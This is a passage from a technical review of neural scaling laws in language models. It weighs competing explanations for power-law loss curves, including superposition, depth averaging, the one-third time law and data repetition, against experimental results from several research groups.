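Even if a power law clearly fits better than the other curves, the fit does not identify what produced it. Novikov (2026) makes this argument for learning in general in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, showing that three different mechanisms lead to curves of the same shape. Outside machine learning, psychologists have debated for decades whether practice improves performance exponentially or as a power law, and in 1936 the engineer T. Wright found that each doubling of total aircraft production cut the labor per aircraft by the same percentage, which is a power law.

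One is a long tail of rare situations, as in Hutter's model. Another is a power-law spectrum, as in the linear models of gradient descent. The third is variation between learners. Suppose that each learner's error falls as e^(−λt), and that the rates λ follow a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to λ^(p−1)·e^(−λ/θ). The average error is then exactly

(1 + θt)^(−p)

The average error across learners becomes a power law even though each learner's error falls exponentially. At late times only the slowest learners still make errors, so the exponent is the same for any distribution of decay rates λ whose density is proportional to λ^(p−1) near zero.

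Novikov concludes that a learner's internal structure cannot be inferred from its learning curve, and argues that the curve's shape mainly reflects the tasks being learned. The softmax theory of Liu and colleagues is a counterexample to the second claim, because it produces a power law from data that contain no power law. It also adds another mechanism to those that cannot be distinguished by the learning curve alone.

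Even in a linear model, the time exponent alone does not determine the constants a and b. The exponent, (a−1)/b, is 1/3 when a and b are both 1.5, but also when a is 1.4 and b is 1.2, or when a is 5/3 and b is 2. Measuring how the saturated loss falls with model size would separate these cases, because the size exponent, a − 1, would be 0.5, 0.4 or 0.67. The time and size exponents together determine the compute exponent, so measuring the compute exponent as well can test the model.

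Other measurements could distinguish the mechanisms. To test a linear theory, a researcher can measure the spectrum of a network's features and how the target depends on them, then check whether the theory predicts the exponent from those measurements, without fitting the loss curve. Bordelon and colleagues' theory did this for linearized image networks. Recording the loss separately for each type of token or subtask would show whether a smooth average is made up of exponentials, sudden drops or many similar power laws. Tracking the growth of the logits, as Liu and colleagues did in Pythia, would test the softmax theory.

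The most direct test changes one suspected cause and leaves the rest alone. An experimenter can remove the power law from the data, as Barkeshli and colleagues did with random walks, or replace the softmax. Novikov points out that experimenters can do this with neural networks, as they never could with human learners, because they control both the network and everything it encounters.

### A law for one recipe

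A fitted law describes models trained with one recipe, and changing the recipe can change the law's constants. Barkeshli and colleagues found a model-size exponent of about 0.5 in small transformers trained with maximal update parameterization, a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with network width. The exponent was 0.35 with the standard rule. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and context length.

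Developers change much more than this between releases. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fit OpenAI's published losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 nats a year before that date and 0.156 afterwards. If OpenAI had kept one recipe and multiplied its compute by the same factor every year, the reducible loss would have shrunk by a constant percentage each year, so the yearly drop in nats would have become smaller. The acceleration therefore points to a change in the recipe, faster growth in compute, or both. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) guesses from public remarks that it was both, with two years of accumulated research coming into use at once and training runs becoming larger.

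A change in measurement could also bend the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and that the published losses may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model has an 11% higher loss per token. The held-out dataset is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

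Measuring how much each part of a training recipe contributes requires new training runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. At that budget, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and newer model designs improved it 3.7-fold. They had to compare the models on question-answering benchmarks because loss on any one dataset can't fairly rank models trained on different datasets.

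## Predictions on which the explanations disagree

Different mechanisms can produce the same loss curve, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by changing the structure of the data, the shape of the network and the number of passes over the text.

### Power laws from data that contain none

In a linear model, a small loss exponent has to come from a power law in the features or the target. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether this also holds for a transformer. They built an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of sharing an edge, with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges. They generated sequences of 50 nodes by random walks that chose among the edges at each node with equal probability. They then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node, with each node as a token.

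A node has about 13 neighbors on average, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of about 2.6 nats. Most nodes have close to the average number of neighbors, and the walker visits them about equally often. Neither the visit frequencies, the transition probabilities, nor the graph's spectrum follows a power law.

The reducible loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and an exponent of 0.75 for data. The best exponential fits had a larger squared error than the power laws, by a factor of 7 for model size and 24 for data.

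Some kind of power law was to be expected, because even a program that only counts transitions has a reducible loss proportional to 1/D, as in Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited case. The exponent of 0.75 is harder to explain. The data contain no power law that could lower it from 1, and the softmax theory predicts one-third.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws may develop in the network's internal activations. They warn that the exponents depended on the fitted range and that the graph experiments needed careful learning-rate tuning. Perfect tuning might remove the power law in model size, because small networks often fail to learn solutions they could represent.

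The researchers then made the data gradually more like language. Their simplest text came from a bigram model, which picks each token according to how often it follows the previous one in web text. Richer text came from small transformers trained on the same web text. The table shows the average exponents for two-layer transformers trained on each kind of data.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
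|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Same graph, unequal transition probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Liu and Gore cite this work to support their view that the exponents are fixed. It does support their claim that the power law in the loss need not come from the data, but it also shows that the data can change the exponent. With the same architecture and vocabulary, the exponent for model size halves between bigram text and natural text. However, Liu and Gore expect fixed exponents only in large, well-trained models, and these small transformers may not qualify.

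### Width and overlapping features

Superposition gives one reason to expect a fixed exponent. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) study a toy model that compresses up to 10,240 features into m numbers and reconstructs them. Feature k is active with probability p_k, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error. They control how many features the model stores by changing the weight decay.

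With ordinary weight decay, the model stores roughly the m most frequent features in separate directions and ignores the others. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, so it follows a power law only if the frequencies do. If the kth most frequent feature has frequency p_k ∝ k^(−b), the loss falls as m^(−(b−1)), as in the quantization model.

Negative weight decay pulls every feature's vector toward length 1, so the model stores all the features and their vectors overlap. In a model of width m, a unit vector's squared components along m perpendicular directions add up to 1 and so average 1/m. Vectors that point evenly in all directions therefore have an average squared overlap of about 1/m. When the model reads out one feature, it also picks up part of every other active feature, in proportion to their overlap. The squared error is therefore proportional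 to 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

This exponent stayed near 1 whether the frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as k^(−1.2). When the frequencies fall steeply, however, rare features with large overlaps dominate the loss, and the exponent approaches 2(b − 1). Word frequencies, with b close to 1, are in the range where the exponent is 1.

Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in four families of open language models, whose losses were consistent with an exponent near 1. The small transformers trained on text are harder for this account to explain. Only their width varied, so if loss were inversely proportional to width, the size exponent should have been about the same for bigram text and natural text. However, the toy model describes only the error from limited width, and these networks had only two layers to process natural text.

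### Depth as averaging

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most layers of a language model lower the loss neither by building up more abstract features nor by following a smooth path in finer steps. They measured how far each layer of the Pythia models turns the vector that represents a token. In the 410-million-parameter model, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers turned it by much smaller, roughly equal angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer made a proportionally smaller turn. Successive changes were only weakly correlated, which does not suggest a smooth path.

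The researchers conclude that the middle layers act as an ensemble. Each layer makes a similar estimate with its own error, and combining the estimates averages out part of the error. The average of ℓ independent errors has a variance proportional to 1/ℓ, so this part of the loss is inversely proportional to depth.

An exponent near 1 is not enough to establish averaging, so the evidence also depends on measurements inside the models. In one experiment, students with 6 to 48 layers imitated a 128-layer teacher. When the teacher's layers had independent weights, the loss fell as about 1/ℓ. When all its layers shared the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent was also near 1 early in training but later rose to 3. With a peaked target, training was so slow that the exponent stayed near 1 for much longer.

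*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that the averaging account does not explain why the layers become so similar. It also notes that in theories of linear attention, power-law scaling with depth depends on the spectrum of the data. Whether the depth exponent is fixed may therefore depend on the nonlinearity of attention.

### A formula with fixed exponents

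Liu and Gore combine the width and depth laws with the one-third law for training time:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + E

In one-pass training with similar schedules, c_D/D^(1/3) can replace the first term.

The familiar law for model size follows from the width and depth terms. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given N, the sum of the two terms is smallest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), so the sum falls as N^(−1/3). Since the data exponent is also 1/3, the compute exponent is 1/6.

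With constants fitted to the Chinchilla runs, the formula is

L = 1.785 + 1084/D^(1/3) + 381/m + 2.98/ℓ

The best width is about 64 times the depth. For example, a model with 64 layers would have a width of 4,096 and 12.9 billion parameters. Limited width adds 0.093 nats to its loss and limited depth adds 0.047. The best amount of data is about 36 tokens per parameter, or 470 billion tokens for this model, and unfinished training then adds 0.140 nats. Halving all three contributions to the loss takes twice the width, twice the depth and eight times the data, which is 64 times the compute.

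The researchers fitted the formula to three model families with the exponents fixed, and checked the exponents in separate fits:

| Model family | Data used | Data excluded | Exponents when free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 models for time, 6 for width and depth | The first one or two checkpoints, and the two smallest models for width and depth | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | The 10 runs with the least data | Width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20; data: 0.34 ± 0.01 |
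| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | The 80 runs with the highest loss | Model size: 0.30 ± 0.01; data: 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The exponents are close to the predicted ones, but the three fits are not equally informative. The Pythia fit for width and depth estimates three constants from only six saturated losses. In Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects. Farseer's size exponent is also about three standard errors below one-third.

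The choice of runs also affects the results. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The two data exponents differ by 0.04, several times their stated uncertainties. Liu and Gore leave out poorly trained runs because they expect the formula to hold only after enough training, and they choose the cutoff that gives the smallest standard errors. This is reasonable for a law that holds only in the limit, but it can also remove the runs that would show other exponents.

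The test of the compute law used estimates of the lowest loss at 7 compute budgets for Chinchilla and 18 for Farseer. Both sets of estimates closely followed C^(−1/6), where C is compute. The test is partly circular, because the curves used to locate each minimum already had exponents of one-third.

The coefficients vary more than the exponents. The best number of tokens per parameter is about 21 for Farseer, 36 for Chinchilla, and 60 ± 38 for Pythia.

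### Early and late training

Cagnetta and colleagues derive their exponents from language statistics, so the values depend on the text. They are 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, about half of one-third. Liu and Gore suggest that the data determine the exponent early in training and that the one-third law applies once the predictions become peaked, so both theories would be right at different stages.

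One difficulty is that each point on Cagnetta and colleagues' curve comes from the end of a full, tuned run, so they did not measure early training. Their datasets were small, but the time law does not cover small datasets as such.

The proposed order is also hard to obtain by adding the two effects. If one part of the loss falls as D^(−0.15) and another as D^(−1/3), and they are equal at some dataset size, the slower-falling part makes up 78% of the total after a thousandfold increase in data. The curve therefore becomes shallower with more data rather than steeper. For the one-third law to take over, the slower part has to run out, for example because longer contexts stop helping.

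Part of the disagreement may come from the fits, since Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract the irreducible loss. Without that subtraction, a power law with an exponent of one-third would have an apparent slope of 0.185 where the irreducible loss was 44% of the total, and 0.141 where it was 58%. Each slope would hold only near one point on its curve. Refitting the same losses with a term for the irreducible loss would show how much of the disagreement is real.

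Exponents vary outside language, as they did across D'Amico and colleagues' image classifiers. Liu and Gore make their claim only for current language models, so these results don't refute it, but they do limit how far it extends.

### Training steps or unique data

The one-third law contains dynamic time but not the amount of data, so it implies Liu and Gore's view that steps rather than data limit pretraining. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* adds the condition that the text be good and varied enough to give accurate gradients. Under that condition, a repeated token should lower the loss about as much as a new one. In a trained-optimum explanation, repetition helps only until the model has learned everything it can from the dataset, after which only new data lower the loss.

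Linear models trained by gradient descent show both behaviors, one after the other. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, calculate when the change happens. They ask how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match K passes over the original.

In one of their models, each example contains a single item, as in Hutter's learner, but gradient descent needs many steps to learn it. Suppose that an item's frequency falls with rank as k^(−f) and its variance falls faster, as k^(−b). A dataset of D examples contains most items up to about rank D^(1/f), while K passes are enough to learn items up to about rank (KD)^(1/b). Repetition stops helping when these ranks are equal, which gives

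K ∝ D^(b/f − 1)

The simulations used f = 3.5 and b = 4.5, for which the predicted exponent is 0.286 and the measured exponent was 0.279. At the predicted exponent, a dataset 100 times larger can usefully be repeated about 3.7 times as often. In ordinary linear regression with a fixed number of features and noisy labels, the useful number of passes grows only as the logarithm of D.

To test this on language, Yan and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens and compared it with a model trained for one pass on 200 billion tokens. Up to about five passes, repeated text was nearly as good as new text. For a dataset of a billion tokens, the benefit of repetition fell to 75% of the benefit of new text at about 5.2 passes, meaning that K passes helped only as much as one pass over new text 0.75K times the size of the dataset. Larger datasets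 reached this point later. The dataset sizes span only a factor of ten, which is too narrow a range to tell whether the number of passes needed to reach this point grows as a logarithm of dataset size or as a small power of it.

This result conflicts with the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, which counts K passes as

1 + 15.4·(1 − e^(−(K−1)/15.4))

passes over new data, whatever the size of the dataset. Four passes count as 3.7, and no number of passes counts as more than 16.4.

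Chai and Xiong varied model size as well. They found that repeating data instead of using new data raises the loss by about

0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (K − 1)·N/D

where D counts only unique tokens. For a model with five unique tokens per parameter, 4 passes raise the loss by about 0.012 bits per byte and 16 passes by about 0.066. Larger models therefore tolerate fewer passes over the same text, but not if the amount of text grows with the model.

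In another experiment, they trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens. For five models with 127 million to 2 billion parameters, the loss was lowest after 15.3, 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and 3.6 passes, and then rose. When they instead gave each model 2.5 unique tokens of web text per parameter, the loss was lowest after about four passes at every size.

Neither Liu and Gore's formula nor one that levels off at a data-dependent floor has a term that could make the loss rise. Bryant and Liu's formula fits these results better because its overfitting term grows with model size and shrinks with unique data. Where the loss reaches its minimum also depends on the training recipe. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, and they note that Kim and colleagues (2026) could keep lowering the loss with larger models on fixed data by using strong weight decay and averaging several models.

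The loss also depends on the order in which text is repeated and on its source, not only on token counts. When Chai and Xiong replayed each portion of the text several times in a row instead of once per pass, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although the models saw the same tokens equally often. After 16 passes over computer code, the loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while for books it had not risen.

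Adding variety to repeated data can help. Chai and Xiong split the same text into different tokens on each pass, which raised the loss after 4 passes but lowered it by 0.154 bits per byte after 16. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports a similar effect in networks that model forces between atoms. In training runs of 100 passes, loss stopped following a power law in compute at some point, but data augmentation, which alters the examples, restored the power law with the same exponent as in one-pass training. These results support Liu's condition that the data be varied enough, and show that repetition alone may not meet that condition.

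Repeating data can do less harm in fine-tuning than in pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many passes over a small set of long reasoning examples with one pass over a larger set, at the same number of steps. Repeating the small set sometimes gave better results. The model had already learned from a large amount of text before fine-tuning, so this result is only weak evidence about how much unique data pretraining needs.

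### Predictions and measurements

| What varies | If the power law comes from the data | If it comes from the network | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power laws removed from the data | No power law, or an exponent of 1 from sampling noise | Power law remains, with the same exponents | Power law remains, with data exponents of 0.68 to 0.75 on random graphs |
| Complexity of the text | Exponents change | Only coefficients change | Size exponent falls from 0.98 to 0.50, and data exponent from 0.55 to 0.41 |
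| Width | Exponent depends on feature frequencies | Loss falls as 1/m | Exponents of 0.87 and 0.98 in two fits to Chinchilla |
| Depth | Exponent depends on the spectrum, in linear attention | Loss falls as 1/ℓ | Exponents of 0.97 and 1.2, with errors of 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Data, in one pass | Exponent depends on the text | Exponent of 1/3 | 0.28 to 0.37 in overall fits to Chinchilla, 0.35 in Farseer, 0.41 to 0.51 in two-layer transformers |
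| Unique data, with many passes | 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText | No prediction from the time law | About 0.15 to 0.19 and 0.13 to 0.16, without subtracting a floor |
| Passes over fixed data | Loss levels off, later for larger datasets | Loss keeps falling if the data are varied enough | Second pass nearly as good as new text; loss later rises in larger models without weight decay |
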